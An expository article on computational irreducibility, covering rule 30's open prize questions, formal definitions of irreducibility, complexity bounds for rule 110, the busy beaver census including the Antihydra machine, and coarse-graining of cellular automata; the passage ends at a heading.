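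If *p*, *q* and *r* are the left, centre and right cells, rule 30's new state is *p* + *q* + *r* + *qr* modulo 2. Without the product *qr*, this would be rule 150, which has shortcuts much like those of rule 90. For example, in the column next to the centre of rule 150's pattern, the *n*th cell (counting the starting row as the first) is black exactly when *n* in binary ends in an odd number of 0s. The product prevents the cancellation that makes such shortcuts possible. The formula for two steps of rule 30 already contains products of products, and Wolfram reports that the formulas keep growing with more steps and show no sign of simplifying.

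### Where rule 30 has formulas

Rule 30 is not without formulas, but the ones that people have found are of little use at the centre of the pattern. Consider the diagonals parallel to the right-hand edge. Each of them repeats, and Nersissian (2026), in *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135*, worked out how to write them with the same ingredients as rule 90. On the eighth diagonal, counting the edge itself as the first, the cell after *n* steps has the state

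C(*n* + 10, 14) + C(*n* + 1, 9) + C(*n*, 16) modulo 2.

Lucas's test shows whether each term is even or odd, however large *n* is. After a million steps all three terms are even, so we know that cell is white without filling in the rows.

The centre column's cell after *n* steps lies on diagonal *n* + 1, so each row needs a new formula, and the formulas soon become very long. Before simplification, the eighth diagonal needs 7 binomial terms. According to *Diagonal Bases and Diagonal Periods of Elementary Cellular Automata* (2026), the 20th needs 105, the 28th needs 499, the 36th needs 3,979 and the 44th needs 64,939. Running rule 30 to the row where the 44th diagonal meets the centre takes fewer than 2,000 cell updates. Writing the formula this way therefore saves no work, though these counts don't rule out a shorter formula for the centre column.

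On the left, the diagonals settle into visible stripes, but the striped region retreats from the centre. Wolfram found that over about 100,000 steps, the region's boundary moved outwards by about 0.252 cells per step on average, with fluctuations that look random. He thinks a fluctuation large enough to carry the stripes across the centre column is unlikely, but knows of no way to rule it out.

### The rule 30 prizes

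Wolfram's prizes, $10,000 each, are for answers to these three questions about the centre column of rule 30, started from a single black cell:

1. Does the column never begin to repeat?
2. Do black and white cells occur equally often in the long run?
3. Does computing the *n*th cell require work that grows at least in proportion to *n*?

All three were still open in October 2026, according to the *Rule 30* page of Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler, an independent project on the problem.

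The first question has seen the most progress. In 1986 the mathematician Erica Jen proved that no two columns of the pattern can both repeat. Her proof runs rule 30 sideways. Anyone who knows the centre cell, the right cell and the new state can work out the left cell, so two adjacent columns determine every column to their left. Suppose that two adjacent columns repeated every 100 rows from row 1,000 onwards. Every column to their left would then do the same. But the column 5,000 places to the left of the centre is white until row 5,000, when the black left-hand edge of the pattern reaches it. If that column repeated every 100 rows from row 1,000, it would have to stay white for ever, because it is still white thousands of rows later.

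A single column does not determine its neighbours, so the argument does not answer the prize question. Condrey (2026), in *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30*, settled the simplest case by proving that if the starting row has a finite, non-zero number of black cells, no column ever becomes permanently black or permanently white. A permanently black column would force the column to its left to be permanently white, and Jen's theorem excludes such a pair. For the white case, suppose the right half of the starting row is fixed, with its first black cell *m* places from the centre. Condrey proved that only one left half will keep the centre white. It has black cells *m* places from the centre and at every odd distance greater than *m*, so it needs infinitely many black cells, which a finite start does not have. In rule 90, by contrast, two black cells placed symmetrically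 about a white centre keep it white for ever, so the proof has to use something particular to rule 30. No one has yet ruled out columns that alternate between black and white or repeat in a longer cycle.

The evidence on the second question is mostly counts. In the first billion cells, Wolfram found 500,025,038 black and 499,974,962 white. The gap of about 50,000 is unremarkable, since a billion tosses of a fair coin would typically leave a gap of tens of thousands. If a fair coin decides every cell of the starting row, the centre cell after *n* steps is provably black with probability exactly one half, because changing the starting cell *n* places to the left always changes the centre cell's colour. But as *Symmetric Nonlinear Cellular Automata as Algebraic References for Rule 30* (2026) acknowledges, this result does not apply to a start from a single black cell, which involves no randomness.

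The third question is whether there is a shortcut. Running the rule takes about *n*² cell updates, and Wolfram knows of no method whose work grows as a smaller power of *n*. He claims in words that the work must grow at least in proportion to *n*, but his formal statement is slightly different, that no method has work bounded by a fixed multiple of *n*. A method that took 5*n* steps would be consistent with the first version but would refute the second. Even if Wolfram is right under either version, there could still be a method that takes far less work than *n*² updates when *n* is large.

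If the centre column of rule 30 eventually repeated, anyone who knew the repeating block could look up the *n*th cell, so a proof that no shortcut exists would also prove that the column never repeats. But a column that never repeats can still be trivial to predict. In the centre column of rule 161, for example, white cells appear exactly at the powers of 2. Wolfram has tried many statistical tests on rule 30's column, as well as compression and neural networks, and has found no regularity. This is reasonable evidence against an easy shortcut but not proof, because the binary digits of π also look random and a fairly short program generates them.

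### A definition of irreducibility

Proving that a system has no shortcut requires an exact definition of a shortcut. Informally, the word can mean a method that reaches the *n*th state faster than the system does, or one that reaches it without going through the earlier states. A method can do one without the other. For example, in 1995 Simon Plouffe discovered how to compute a binary digit of π without computing the ones before it, but the work still grows at least in proportion to the digit's position.

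It would be too strict to call a system irreducible only if every method goes through exactly the same states. Somebody could run rule 30 with the colours swapped throughout and swap them back at the end. The program would never write down a true row of rule 30 until the last one, but nobody would call it a shortcut. Zwirn and Delahaye therefore allow for disguises of this kind, in three stages:

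- An enumerating machine is a Turing machine that receives a number *n* and writes out the system's states in order, from the first to the *n*th. It is efficient if no other enumerating machine is faster by more than a constant factor. For rule 30, an efficient one takes about *n*² steps.
- An approximation of an enumerating machine writes out a series of intermediate results instead. A second, fixed machine can turn each of these into the true state, in much less time than the efficient machine spends on an average state.
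- A system is computationally irreducible if every Turing machine that gives the correct *n*th state for every *n* is an approximation of an enumerating machine.

From this they prove that if a system is irreducible, no machine computes its *n*th state faster than an efficient enumerating machine, apart from a constant factor. Any machine that gives the right states is, by the definition, an approximation, so we can pause it whenever it writes an intermediate result and use the second machine to write out the true state. The result is an enumerating machine. The pauses add very little to the total time, so the original machine takes about as long as this new one, which can't be faster than the efficient one by more than a constant factor.

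Zwirn (2013), in *Computational Irreducibility and Computational Analogy*, revised the definition to give the second machine more time. A row of rule 30 after *n* steps has about 2*n* cells, and the original time limit was too short even to write one out. He also considered a sequence that gives the values of an irreducible function *f* at odd positions and a 1 at every even position. Half of its values are trivial to compute, so it is not irreducible at every *n*, but it seems wrong to call it reducible. Zwirn therefore calls a function strongly irreducible if the condition holds for every *n*, and simply irreducible if it holds for infinitely many.

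Both versions concern a single machine that must work for all *n*. They cannot apply to one finite fact because, as Zwirn and Delahaye remark, the fastest program for a fixed answer just prints it. The R pentomino is therefore not irreducible under either version, even though it is Bedau's example of something that only simulation can reveal. That its growth stops after 1103 steps is one finite fact. Its state after *n* steps, for every *n*, is not irreducible either, because from step 1103 onwards the pattern consists of small remnants and escaping gliders whose future anyone can calculate.

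Langton's ant moves over a grid of squares, turning right on black and left on white and changing the colour of each square it leaves. *Explaining Emergence* (Zwirn, 2023) lists it among the likely cases of irreducibility. From a blank grid, however, the ant wanders for about 10,000 steps and then builds a straight road by repeating a cycle of 104 steps for ever. A program that stores the steps before the road begins and then counts cycles can give the ant's position at any later time almost at once.

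Other candidates have failed too. Zwirn and Delahaye's list included the powers of 2 in ordinary decimal notation and the *n*th prime number, but by their own theorem neither sequence is irreducible, because both can be computed faster than by going through every term. One can compute a large power by squaring repeatedly, which skips most of the smaller powers, as Zwirn pointed out in 2013 for the powers of 3. With fast multiplication, this is much quicker than writing out all the powers in turn. Mathematicians since Ernst Meissel in the nineteenth century have known how to count the primes below a number without listing them, and modern versions of his method find the *n*th prime in far fewer than *n* steps.

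Rules 30 and 110 were on the same list and are still unsettled. In 2023 Zwirn wrote that a proof for any of the candidates was "currently out of reach", and that the existence of irreducible functions was an open problem. So the theorem is sound, but nobody has found a system it applies to. A proof would have to rule out every possible faster method, including ones that look nothing like the system, and mathematicians can rarely do that for a specific calculation. According to Wolfram, most of the explicit lower bounds they have are little more than the time it takes to read the input.

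### What complexity theory can prove

Computer scientists can prove that some calculations are slow if the question covers all programs together. The time hierarchy theorem shows that even slightly more time lets a computer solve more problems. For example, a Turing machine can solve some problems in about *n*² (log *n*)² steps, but not in *n*² steps, where *n* is the length of the input.

The proof is the halting argument with a time limit. It uses a program D that takes the text of any yes-or-no program *p*, runs *p* on that text for *n*² steps, where *n* is the length of the text, and gives the opposite answer if *p* has answered by then. No program can do D's job within *n*² steps, because when run on its own text it would have to give the opposite of its own answer. D itself needs a little more than *n*² steps, because it has to look up *p*'s instructions and count the steps as it runs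 them.

Zwirn and Delahaye use this to show that no single method can predict the output of every program on a universal Turing machine much faster than the machine runs it. A universal machine runs any program with only a modest delay, so such a method would also do D's job faster than is possible. The argument doesn't depend on an unproven conjecture.

Applying this to a cellular automaton requires attention to how fast the automaton can simulate a Turing machine. In Cook's proof that rule 110 is universal, the number of steps the simulation takes grows exponentially with the length of the Turing machine's computation. In 2006 the computer scientists Turlough Neary and Damien Woods found a faster simulation, in which the number of steps grows only as a fixed power of that length.

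Their result and the hierarchy theorem together rule out a shortcut for rule 110 like the one for rule 90. Rule 90's shortcut works from every starting row, and the work per cell depends on the number of digits in *t* rather than on *t* itself. If rule 110 had such a shortcut, we could encode any long computation in a row and get its result in a tiny fraction of the time it needs according to the theorem. Smaller savings would not lead to a contradiction. For example, if rule 110 needs *T*³ steps to imitate *T* steps of a Turing machine, a method that cut the work to its cube root would still take *T* steps, the same as the Turing machine.

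Neary and Woods drew a different conclusion, about parallel computers. Suppose the starting row has *n* cells and we want the state of one cell after *n* steps. An ordinary computer can fill in the rows in about *n*² updates. A computer with a processor for every cell could update a whole row at once and finish in *n* rounds. For rule 90, a computer with still more processors could do much better, because about log *n* jumps are enough and the processors can carry out each jump on all the cells together.

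Predicting rule 110 probably can't be sped up enormously by parallel computing. P is the class of problems that an ordinary computer can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of the input's size. NC is the class that a parallel computer can solve in time bounded by a fixed power of the logarithm of that size, using a number of processors bounded by a fixed power of the size. Neary and Woods proved that predicting rule 110 is P-complete, so if it were in NC, every problem in P would be too. Every calculation that is feasible on one processor could then be sped up enormously by running it in parallel. Most complexity theorists expect P and NC to be different, but the conclusion about rule 110 depends on that assumption, unlike the conclusion from the hierarchy theorem.

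Both results concern methods that must work for every starting row, so they don't settle whether a particular row has a shortcut. The rows on which such methods fail contain encoded programs. Rule 110 started from an all-white row, for example, stays white for ever, so predicting it takes no work. Predicting the state after *n* steps from one fixed start is also a different kind of problem, because the only input is *n* and there is nowhere to put a program. Rule 110 could therefore have a shortcut from a single black cell even though it has none in general, and rule 30 could lack a shortcut from a single black cell without being universal. Wolfram expects that rule 30 is universal, but nobody has proved it. He sees none of the separate moving structures that Cook used as parts in rule 110, so he has no obvious way to begin a proof.

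A single run can provably have no large shortcut. By the hierarchy theorem, there is a yes-or-no question about whole numbers that a machine can answer for the number *n* in about *n*³ steps, but that no machine can answer for every *n* within *n*² steps. A machine can start on a blank tape and answer this question for 1, then 2, then 3, and so on, reaching *n* after roughly *n*⁴ steps. No method can find all its answers in less than about the square root of that many steps. This is much weaker than irreducibility, but it shows that predicting a run from a single starting state can be provably hard. There is still no such proof for a system that nobody designed for the purpose.

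### Whether irreducible means unpredictable

If somebody did prove that rule 30 was irreducible, it would be natural to conclude that it was unpredictable. Several accounts of emergence infer unpredictability from irreducibility. Zwirn describes irreducibility as the objective part of emergence and our surprise as the subjective part.

Hamed Tabatabaei Ghomi, a philosopher of science, objected in a 2022 paper, *Setting the Demons Loose*, that irreducibility guarantees neither unpredictability nor emergence. Irreducibility rules out a faster prediction only if the prediction has to be perfectly precise, and scientists usually accept much less precision than that. A weather forecaster who gets tomorrow's temperature right to within a degree has predicted it, and an irreducible system could be predictable in the same sense.

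The formal definitions support this objection, because they mention only exact values. Let *f* be a strongly irreducible sequence of 0s and 1s, and define a new sequence by *g*(*n*) = 10*n* + *f*(*n*). Zwirn proved that if we can quickly compute each of two functions from the other, given *n*, then either both are strongly irreducible or neither is. We can do that here, because *f*(*n*) is the last digit of *g*(*n*), so *g* is also strongly irreducible. Yet we can predict every value of *g* to within 1 by multiplying *n* by 10.

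Zwirn's example of a sequence with free values at the even positions can be made even sparser, with a value of *f* only once in every thousand places and 1s everywhere else. This sequence is still meant to count as irreducible under his weaker definition. Yet somebody who accepts occasional mistakes can always guess 1 and be right at least 99.9 per cent of the time.

Rule 30 is partly predictable in this sense. According to MathWorld's *Rule 30*, the number of black cells after *n* steps stays very close to *n*, so a person can estimate the count for a row without computing the row. People can also predict large-scale features of some other automata after discarding detail.

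This objection shows only that irreducibility doesn't guarantee unpredictability; irreducible systems may still be hard to forecast. Approximation doesn't help with the centre column of rule 30, because each cell is either black or white. A partial prediction would have to be a guess that is right more than half the time, and none of Wolfram's tests has produced one. For years his company used finite versions of rule 30 to generate random numbers in its software, and nobody reported a flaw in their randomness. People who call the column unpredictable are relying on the claim that no fast method does noticeably better than tossing a coin. That may well be true, but it doesn't follow from irreducibility and would need its own proof.

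Irreducibility works less well as a definition of emergence. It would count the sequence 10*n* + *f*(*n*) as emergent, although the sequence follows a straight line at large scales. It would also exclude the R pentomino and Langton's ant, because both eventually settle into a routine that a short program can predict for ever, even though they surprise nearly everyone who watches them.

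## A census of the smallest Turing machines

By the halting theorem, every method for predicting whether Turing machines halt fails on some of them, but the theorem doesn't show how small those machines can be. To find out, people have taken every machine of a given size, started it on a blank tape and tried to determine whether it ever halts. They have succeeded for all machines with up to five states, but with six states they have run into an unsolved problem in number theory.

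### The busy beaver function

The mathematician Tibor Radó turned this census into a game in 1962, which he called Busy Beaver. Take every machine with *n* states and two symbols, start each on a tape full of 0s, and discard the ones that never halt. S(*n*) is the number of steps taken by the machine that runs longest before halting. The two-state machine traced earlier, which halts after six steps, is a winner for its size. Mathematicians know five values:

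| States | S(*n*) | Proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | immediate |
| 2 | 6 | Radó, 1962 |
| 3 | 21 | Shen Lin and Radó, 1965 |
| 4 | 107 | Allen Brady, published 1983 |
| 5 | 47,176,870 | Blanchard and colleagues, 2024 |

No program can compute S(*n*) for every *n*. If one could, we could run any *n*-state machine for S(*n*) steps, and if it was still running, we would know that it never halts. This would solve the halting problem for blank tapes, and therefore for all tapes, since we can give any machine extra states that write the tape we want before it starts. The same argument rules out a program that computes an upper limit on S(*n*) for every *n*, so S eventually outgrows every function that a program can compute.

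People can still prove single values, though each proof has to account for every machine of that size.

### How five states were settled

In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found a five-state machine that halts after 47,176,870 steps. Proving that this is the maximum required showing that every other five-state machine either halts within that many steps or never halts. In 1963 Radó had written of the four-state values that "the situation seems to be entirely hopeless at present". Brady later determined those values, but in 1990 he predicted that nobody would ever prove the five-state value.

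The proof came from an online collaboration that Tristan Stérin, then a graduate student, started in 2022. Most of the contributors had no academic post, and some are known only by pseudonyms. One of these, mxdys, assembled the final version in 2024 in Coq, a program that checks every step of a formal proof. Such checking matters because earlier attempts were hard to trust. Brady's four-state proof, for example, relied partly on his reading long printouts and satisfying himself that the remaining machines would never stop.

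A five-state table has ten entries. Each can be empty or contain one of 20 instructions (two symbols to write, two directions and five next states), so there are 21¹⁰ = 16,679,880,978,201 tables. Blanchard and colleagues cut this number down by filling in an entry only when the machine reaches it:

1. Start with an empty table. The machine needs an instruction for state A on reading 0. Only four of the 20 are worth trying, because a first move to the left gives a mirror image, and going to C, D or E instead of B only changes a name.
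2. If the instruction is "write 0, move right, stay in A", the head moves right for ever and the other nine entries don't matter. This one case covers 21⁹ tables, or about 794 billion.
3. If the instruction is "write 1, move right, go to B", the machine reaches another empty entry, for state B on reading 0. There are now 12 instructions to try, since the next state can be A, B or the first unused one, C.
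4. Carry on in the same way each time a machine halts at an empty entry.

This left 181,385,789 machines, about one for every 92,000 tables. The collaboration then ran them through a series of deciders, programs that examine a machine and, after a finite time, return "halts", "never halts" or "unknown". No decider can settle every machine, but several together can settle many.

The first decider looks for loops. Some machines return to the same state, tape and head position. Many more repeat the same behaviour further along the tape, much as a glider does in Life. This check settled 97 per cent of the machines, including those that halted while it ran.

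Most of the rest needed a different argument, which the following three-state machine illustrates:

| State | On reading 0 | On reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move left, stay in A |
| B | write 1, move left, go to C | write 1, move right, stay in B |
| C | empty: halt | write 1, move left, go to A |

The head sweeps back and forth over a growing block of 1s, so the machine never loops. It would halt only if it read a 0 in state C. The proof that it can't uses all the situations in which the 1s form a single unbroken block and the head is on the block in any state, just off its left end in state A, or just off its right end in state B. The machine is in one of these situations after its first step, and the table shows that each of them leads to another. In all of them, a head in state C is on a 1, so the machine never halts. Many of these situations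 never occur in the actual run, but the proof still holds, and a loose description is much easier to check than an exact one. The deciders search for suitable descriptions automatically.

| How the machines were settled | Number |
|---|---|
| Short runs and loops | 175,373,810 |
| Descriptions found by a decider | 6,011,719 |
| Descriptions found beforehand and supplied to the proof | 40 |
| Runs of up to 47,176,870 steps, ending in a halt | 183 |
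| Conversion into a machine already settled | 24 |
| Individual proofs | 13 |

The 13 machines in the last row had long been known to be difficult. In 2003 Georgi Georgiev, a programmer who goes by Skelet, published a search program that left 43 machines unsolved. All 13 were either among these or among others that he said he had solved by hand. Skelet #10 runs two counters in a number system whose digits stand for Fibonacci numbers (1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and so on) instead of powers of two. Skelet #17 carries out a disguised version of the Gray code, a way of counting in which only one binary digit changes at a time. The proof for Skelet #17 takes up almost 7,000 lines of Coq.

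Skelet #1 behaves chaotically for more than 5.41 × 10⁵¹ steps and then falls into a loop. A computer that carried out 10¹⁸ steps a second would need more than 10¹⁶ times the age of the universe to get that far. Contributors found the loop only because they had worked out how to skip enormous numbers of steps at once. Somebody who watched only the first trillion steps could have wrongly concluded that the disorder would last for ever, or that no steps could be skipped.

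### A lower bound for six states

The longest-running six-state machine that anyone has proved to halt, which mxdys found in June 2025, takes more than 2↑↑↑5 steps. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* explains the arrows. Two arrows mean a tower of powers, so 2↑↑4 is a tower of four 2s:

2^(2^(2^2)) = 2^(2^4) = 2^16 = 65,536.

A tower of five 2s already has 19,729 digits. Three arrows repeat the two-arrow operation:

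- 2↑↑↑2 = 2↑↑2 = 4
- 2↑↑↑3 = 2↑↑4 = 65,536
- 2↑↑↑4 is a tower of 65,536 2s.
- 2↑↑↑5 is a tower of 2s whose height is the previous number.

Nobody ran this machine to the end. A program can sometimes prove a general rule about a machine, for example that a block of *k* 1s always turns into a block of some much larger, known length. It can then apply the rule instead of simulating each step. Which rule comes next may depend on a remainder. According to *BB(6)*, a page on the collaboration's BusyBeaverWiki, for one previous record-holder the program had to find the remainders when numbers far too large to write down are divided by 3. Such remainders can be found without writing the numbers out. For example, successive powers of 2 leave remainders of 2 and 1 in turn, and a tower of two or more 2s is 2 raised to an even power, so it leaves 1.

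These record-holders therefore have shortcuts that skip an enormous number of steps. We know that they halt, and roughly when, although no physical computer could ever run them that far. The difficulty with six states comes mostly from machines that seem never to halt.

### Antihydra

In June 2024 mxdys drew attention to a six-state machine that contributors soon named Antihydra. This is all of it:

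| State | On reading 0 | On reading 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A | write 1, move right, go to B | write 1, move right, stay in A |
| B | write 0, move left, go to C | write 1, move left, go to E |
| C | write 1, move left, go to D | write 1, move left, stay in C |
| D | write 1, move left, go to A | write 0, move left, go to B |
| E | write 1, move left, go to F | write 1, move right, stay in E |
| F | empty: halt | write 0, move right, go to A |

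After 11 steps the tape holds four 1s, and the head is just to the right of them in state E. From then on the tape keeps returning to the same form: a block of *a* 1s, a single 0, a block of *b* 1s, and the head just to the right in state E. At first *a* is 0 and *b* is 4. BusyBeaverWiki's *Antihydra* proves how the machine gets from one such form to the next. The machine uses up the block of *b* 1s two at a time, and for every two it adds three to a new block on the right, so the new block is about one and a half times as long. It also increases *a* by 2 if *b* is even, or reduces *a* by 1 if *b* is odd. If *b* is odd and *a* is already 0, the head ends up on a 0 in state F, and the machine halts.

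Substituting *n* = *b* + 4 simplifies the arithmetic. *n* starts at 8 and a counter starts at 0. Each round adds 2 to the counter if *n* is even and subtracts 1 if it is odd, then replaces *n* with 3*n*/2, rounded down. Antihydra halts if the counter ever falls below 0.

| Round | *n* | Even or odd | Counter afterwards | Machine steps in the round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | even | 2 | 47 |
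| 2 | 12 | even | 4 | 111 |
| 3 | 18 | even | 6 | 250 |
| 4 | 27 | odd | 5 | 500 |
| 5 | 40 | even | 7 | 1,209 |
| 6 | 60 | even | 9 | 2,713 |
| 7 | 90 | even | 11 | 6,092 |
| 8 | 135 | odd | 10 | 13,460 |

So Antihydra halts if and only if, at some point, the odd values of *n* outnumber the even ones by more than two to one.

This resembles the Collatz conjecture, which has an equally simple rule. The rule halves a positive whole number if it is even, and triples it and adds one if it is odd. According to the conjecture, repeating these steps eventually leads every starting number to 1. In both problems the rule depends on whether the current number is even or odd, and mathematicians have very few tools for proving how evens and odds will be distributed in the long run.

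Antihydra's numbers follow a formula. After *t* rounds, *n* is *K* × (3/2)ᵗ rounded down, plus one, for a certain constant *K*. But as far as anyone knows, the way to get the digits of *K* is to compute the sequence, so the formula doesn't help. It does connect Antihydra to an old question of the mathematician Kurt Mahler about the fractional parts of multiples of (3/2)ᵗ, which is also unsolved.

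Shortcuts let us find Antihydra's state at extremely distant times, but we still can't rule out a halt at some later time. Each round takes about 2.25 times as many machine steps as the one before, yet people have followed the arithmetic for 2³⁸ rounds, or about 275 billion. A program can also speed up the arithmetic. Whether *n* is even or odd over the next *t* rounds depends only on its last *t* binary digits, so the program can work on those digits alone and then correct the rest of the number with one large multiplication. The mathematician Greg Kuperberg wrote a program that uses this idea repeatedly. Its running time is almost proportional to the number of rounds, while the obvious method takes time proportional to the square of that number.

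Nearly everyone who has looked at it thinks that Antihydra never halts, because of an argument from probability. Suppose that each *n* is even or odd like the toss of a fair coin. The counter then goes up by 2 or down by 1 with equal chances, so on average it rises by half a point per round. Let *r* be the probability that it ever falls below its present level. With probability 1/2 it does so at once. Otherwise it has gone up by 2 and has to fall three levels, which has probability *r*³. Hence

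*r* = 1/2 + *r*³/2.

The relevant solution is *r* = (√5 − 1)/2, or about 0.618. After 2³⁸ rounds the counter is above 2³⁷, and the probability that it ever falls below 0 is less than *r* raised to the power 2³⁷. Written as a decimal, this number begins with more than 28 billion zeros.

The number 8 determines the whole sequence, so nothing in it is random. The calculation nevertheless assumes that its evens and odds behave more or less like random ones, which a proof would have to establish. The first 275 billion rounds are good evidence for this assumption, but they can't exclude a very long run of odd numbers later. Blanchard and colleagues borrow Conway's word "probviously" for conclusions of this kind. They mention that poor probabilistic models have predicted that certain machines would definitely halt, and that people then proved these machines never halt.

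Some other six-state machines are harder to predict. By a similar estimate, one has about a 2 in 5 chance of halting and a 3 in 5 chance of falling into a loop. A person can copy out its table in a minute, but no one can confidently guess what it will do.

### The machines that remain

The search through six-state machines covers about 33 billion of them, after the same kind of reduction as for five states. BusyBeaverWiki keeps dated lists of the ones that nobody has settled:

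| Date | Undecided six-state machines |
|---|---|
| 10 May 2023 | 1,458,704 |
| 27 May 2023 | 181,851 |
| 28 June 2024 | 9,366 |
| 30 December 2025 | 1,326 |
| 31 August 2026 | 999 |
| 30 September 2026 | 797 |
| 30 October 2026 | 608 |

The later figures count machines only once if settling one would settle the other. Without that allowance, the last figure is 1,303.

AI has played a growing part in this work. Blanchard and colleagues reported that AI systems could prove 58 per cent of the first 100 lemmas in the formal proof for four states. In February 2026, Stérin reported in *Opus 4.6 is great at formal proofs (Rocq/Lean4)* that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had proved 258 of the proof's 260 lemmas with no human help beyond the prompt. In July, Marcelo Fornet used Claude to translate nearly all of the five-state proof into Lean, another proof checker, and the translation was complete by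 the end of the month.

BusyBeaverWiki's monthly bulletin *TMBR* (2026) reports that in August mxdys used a language model to write proofs for 20 undecided six-state machines. The model had also produced 32 other formal proofs and helped find settings that let existing deciders settle ten more machines. The number of solved machines rose clearly in September, and that month's *TMBR* lists the increasing use of AI as a large factor. People still contribute in other ways, for example by simulating machines until they halt.

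Antihydra is still on the list, and so are more than a dozen machines with similar arithmetic. Blanchard and colleagues predict that nobody will ever prove the value of S(6), and they admit that they are following a tradition of pessimistic predictions. Radó's and Brady's both failed, so expert pessimism is weak evidence here. But Radó and Brady were daunted mainly by the number of machines and the lack of methods, whereas anyone who proves S(6) will also have to answer Antihydra's question about odd and even numbers, which arises from a table with only eleven filled entries.

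### Machines that set theory can't settle

A better idea may be enough to settle whether Antihydra halts. For some larger machines, mathematicians have proved that the standard axioms of mathematics cannot settle the question.

The axioms are those of Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, or ZF, from which mathematicians can derive almost all ordinary mathematics. One can build a machine that works through every possible proof from these axioms and halts if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If the axioms don't contradict each other, the machine runs for ever. But Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so ZF can't prove that the machine never halts. Aaronson explains in *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory* that if the machine has *k* states, ZF can't determine S(*k*) or any later value, because anyone who had proved the value of S(*k*) could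 prove that the machine never halts by running it for that many steps.

The proofs described earlier showed that such machines must exist for any sound list of axioms. Here people have written them down, and the number of states has fallen a long way:

| Date | States | Who found the machine |
|---|---|---|
| May 2016 | 7,910 | Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson |
| May 2016 | 748 | Stefan O'Rear |
| July 2024 | 643 | Rohan Ridenour |
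| August 2025 | 432 | Andrew Wade |
| 11 October 2026 | 335 | Jeff Ketchersid |
| 13 October 2026 | 254 | Mira, with ChatGPT |
| 19 October 2026 | 230 | Elliot Glazer, with ChatGPT |
| 21 October 2026 | 215 | Vladimir Reshetnikov |

These figures come from BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*. Computer-checked proofs exist for the last three machines, and Claude helped write all of them. Adding the axiom of choice, which most mathematicians also accept, does not change which machines can be proved to run for ever. In November theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on news of a 192-state machine that somebody had found with an OpenAI model. That machine searches for a contradiction in New Foundations, a different set theory, so the figure for ZF remains 215.

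Hardly any mathematician expects a contradiction in ZF, so hardly any expects the 215-state machine to halt, and anyone who assumes that ZF is consistent can prove that it runs forever. Machines of this kind were built deliberately, whereas Antihydra turned up in a search. Nobody has shown that ZF cannot settle whether Antihydra, or any other six-state machine, halts.

The smallest number of states at which ZF fails is between 6 and 215. Aaronson conjectured in 2020 that it is at most 20. After the new six-state record in 2025, he wrote in a comment on *BusyBeaver(6) is really quite large* that he should lower his guess, but that he had no real idea. Long running times suggest that small machines can do complicated things, but they are only indirect evidence about what axioms can prove.

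### One tape for each machine

The five-state result covers every machine, but only a single run of each, starting from a blank tape. Blanchard and colleagues leave open whether some five-state, two-symbol machine is universal. If one is, no procedure can determine for every starting tape whether that machine halts, even though the published list already gives its behaviour on a blank tape. A blank start reveals just as little about the Game of Life. An empty grid stays empty for ever, so a census of cellular automata that tried only empty grids would find no activity in Life.

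Hard cases are extremely rare in the census, but its proportions can't be read as odds for the natural world. Loops and short runs account for 97 per cent of the five-state machines, and only 13 out of 181 million needed a proof of their own. These figures depend on the method of counting. The reduction merges 794 billion tables into one machine in the simplest case, and it leaves out machines with no empty entry, since these obviously never halt. A different but equally reasonable way of listing machines would give different percentages. Natural systems also aren't drawn with equal chances from a list of tables or started from a blank tape. A bacterium begins with a genome and a cell full of molecules inherited from a long line of survivors.

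## Computer experiments on predicting cellular automata

The census of Turing machines concerned one exact fact, whether each machine halts. Physicists can calculate the pressure of a gas without following its molecules, because the pressure depends only on averages. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld (2004) investigated whether cellular automata can also be predicted without following every cell. They gave a fuller account in *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006).

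### Running a coarser rule instead

Their method starts by dividing the row into blocks of *N* cells. A projection, *P*, replaces each block with a single coarse cell and discards some of the detail. The aim is to find a coarse rule, *B*, that can run on these coarse cells alone. If *A* is the original rule, the condition is

*P*(*N* steps of *A*) = one step of *B* on *P*(start)

for every starting row. In other words, running the original rule and then projecting must give the same row as projecting first and then running the coarse rule. Israeli and Goldenfeld required this to hold exactly, with no approximation. If it holds for one coarse step, it holds for any number of them, so anyone who only wants the coarse picture never has to compute the fine one. Each coarse update then replaces *N*² updates of single cells.

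The original rule runs for *N* steps because influences travel one cell per step. A block's state after *N* steps therefore depends only on the earlier states of that block and the blocks on either side, so the coarse rule also needs only nearest neighbours. The attempt fails if two sets of three blocks have the same projection but lead to blocks with different projections.

Rule 128 is a simple example. It makes a cell black only if the cell and both its neighbours are black, so black stretches shrink from both ends. Take blocks of two cells, and count a block as black only if both its cells are. For both cells to be black after two steps, the two cells on either side of the block must also have been black at the start. That makes six cells, which are exactly the block and its two neighbours. A coarse cell is therefore black at the next coarse step only if it and both its neighbours are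 black now, which is rule 128 again. Here is one case, with 1 for black:

```
           original row            coarse row
start      00 11 11 11 10 00       0 1 1 1 0 0
step 1     00 01 11 11 00 00
step 2     00 00 11 10 00 00       0 0 1 0 0 0
```

Applying rule 128 once to the upper coarse row gives the lower one. The single black cell to the right of the surviving pair does not appear in the coarse picture because the projection maps 10, 01 and 00 to the same value.

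Rule 146 is more surprising, because its patterns look random. It makes a cell black if the three cells above it are 111, 100 or 001. Israeli and Goldenfeld found that rule 146 also turns into rule 128 when cells are grouped in blocks of three, with a block again counted as black only if all its cells are black. This works because three black cells in a row can come only from five in a row in the previous step. A long black stretch therefore loses a cell at each end at every step, and no new one forms.

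The forecast is correct, but it leaves out most of what happens. From a typical random start, the long black stretches soon vanish. The coarse picture then stays white forever, while the shorter stretches go on producing the random-looking pattern. A change to the start that the projection hides can spread without limit through the fine pattern while the coarse picture stays the same.

Some coarse descriptions keep more of what people care about. Rule 184, which was never hard to predict, is a simple model of one-lane traffic. Each black cell is a car that moves right whenever the next cell is empty. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of two and kept only the number of cars in each block (none, one or two). The resulting three-state rule tracks empty road, flowing traffic and jams, but not individual cars.

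### What happened to rule 110

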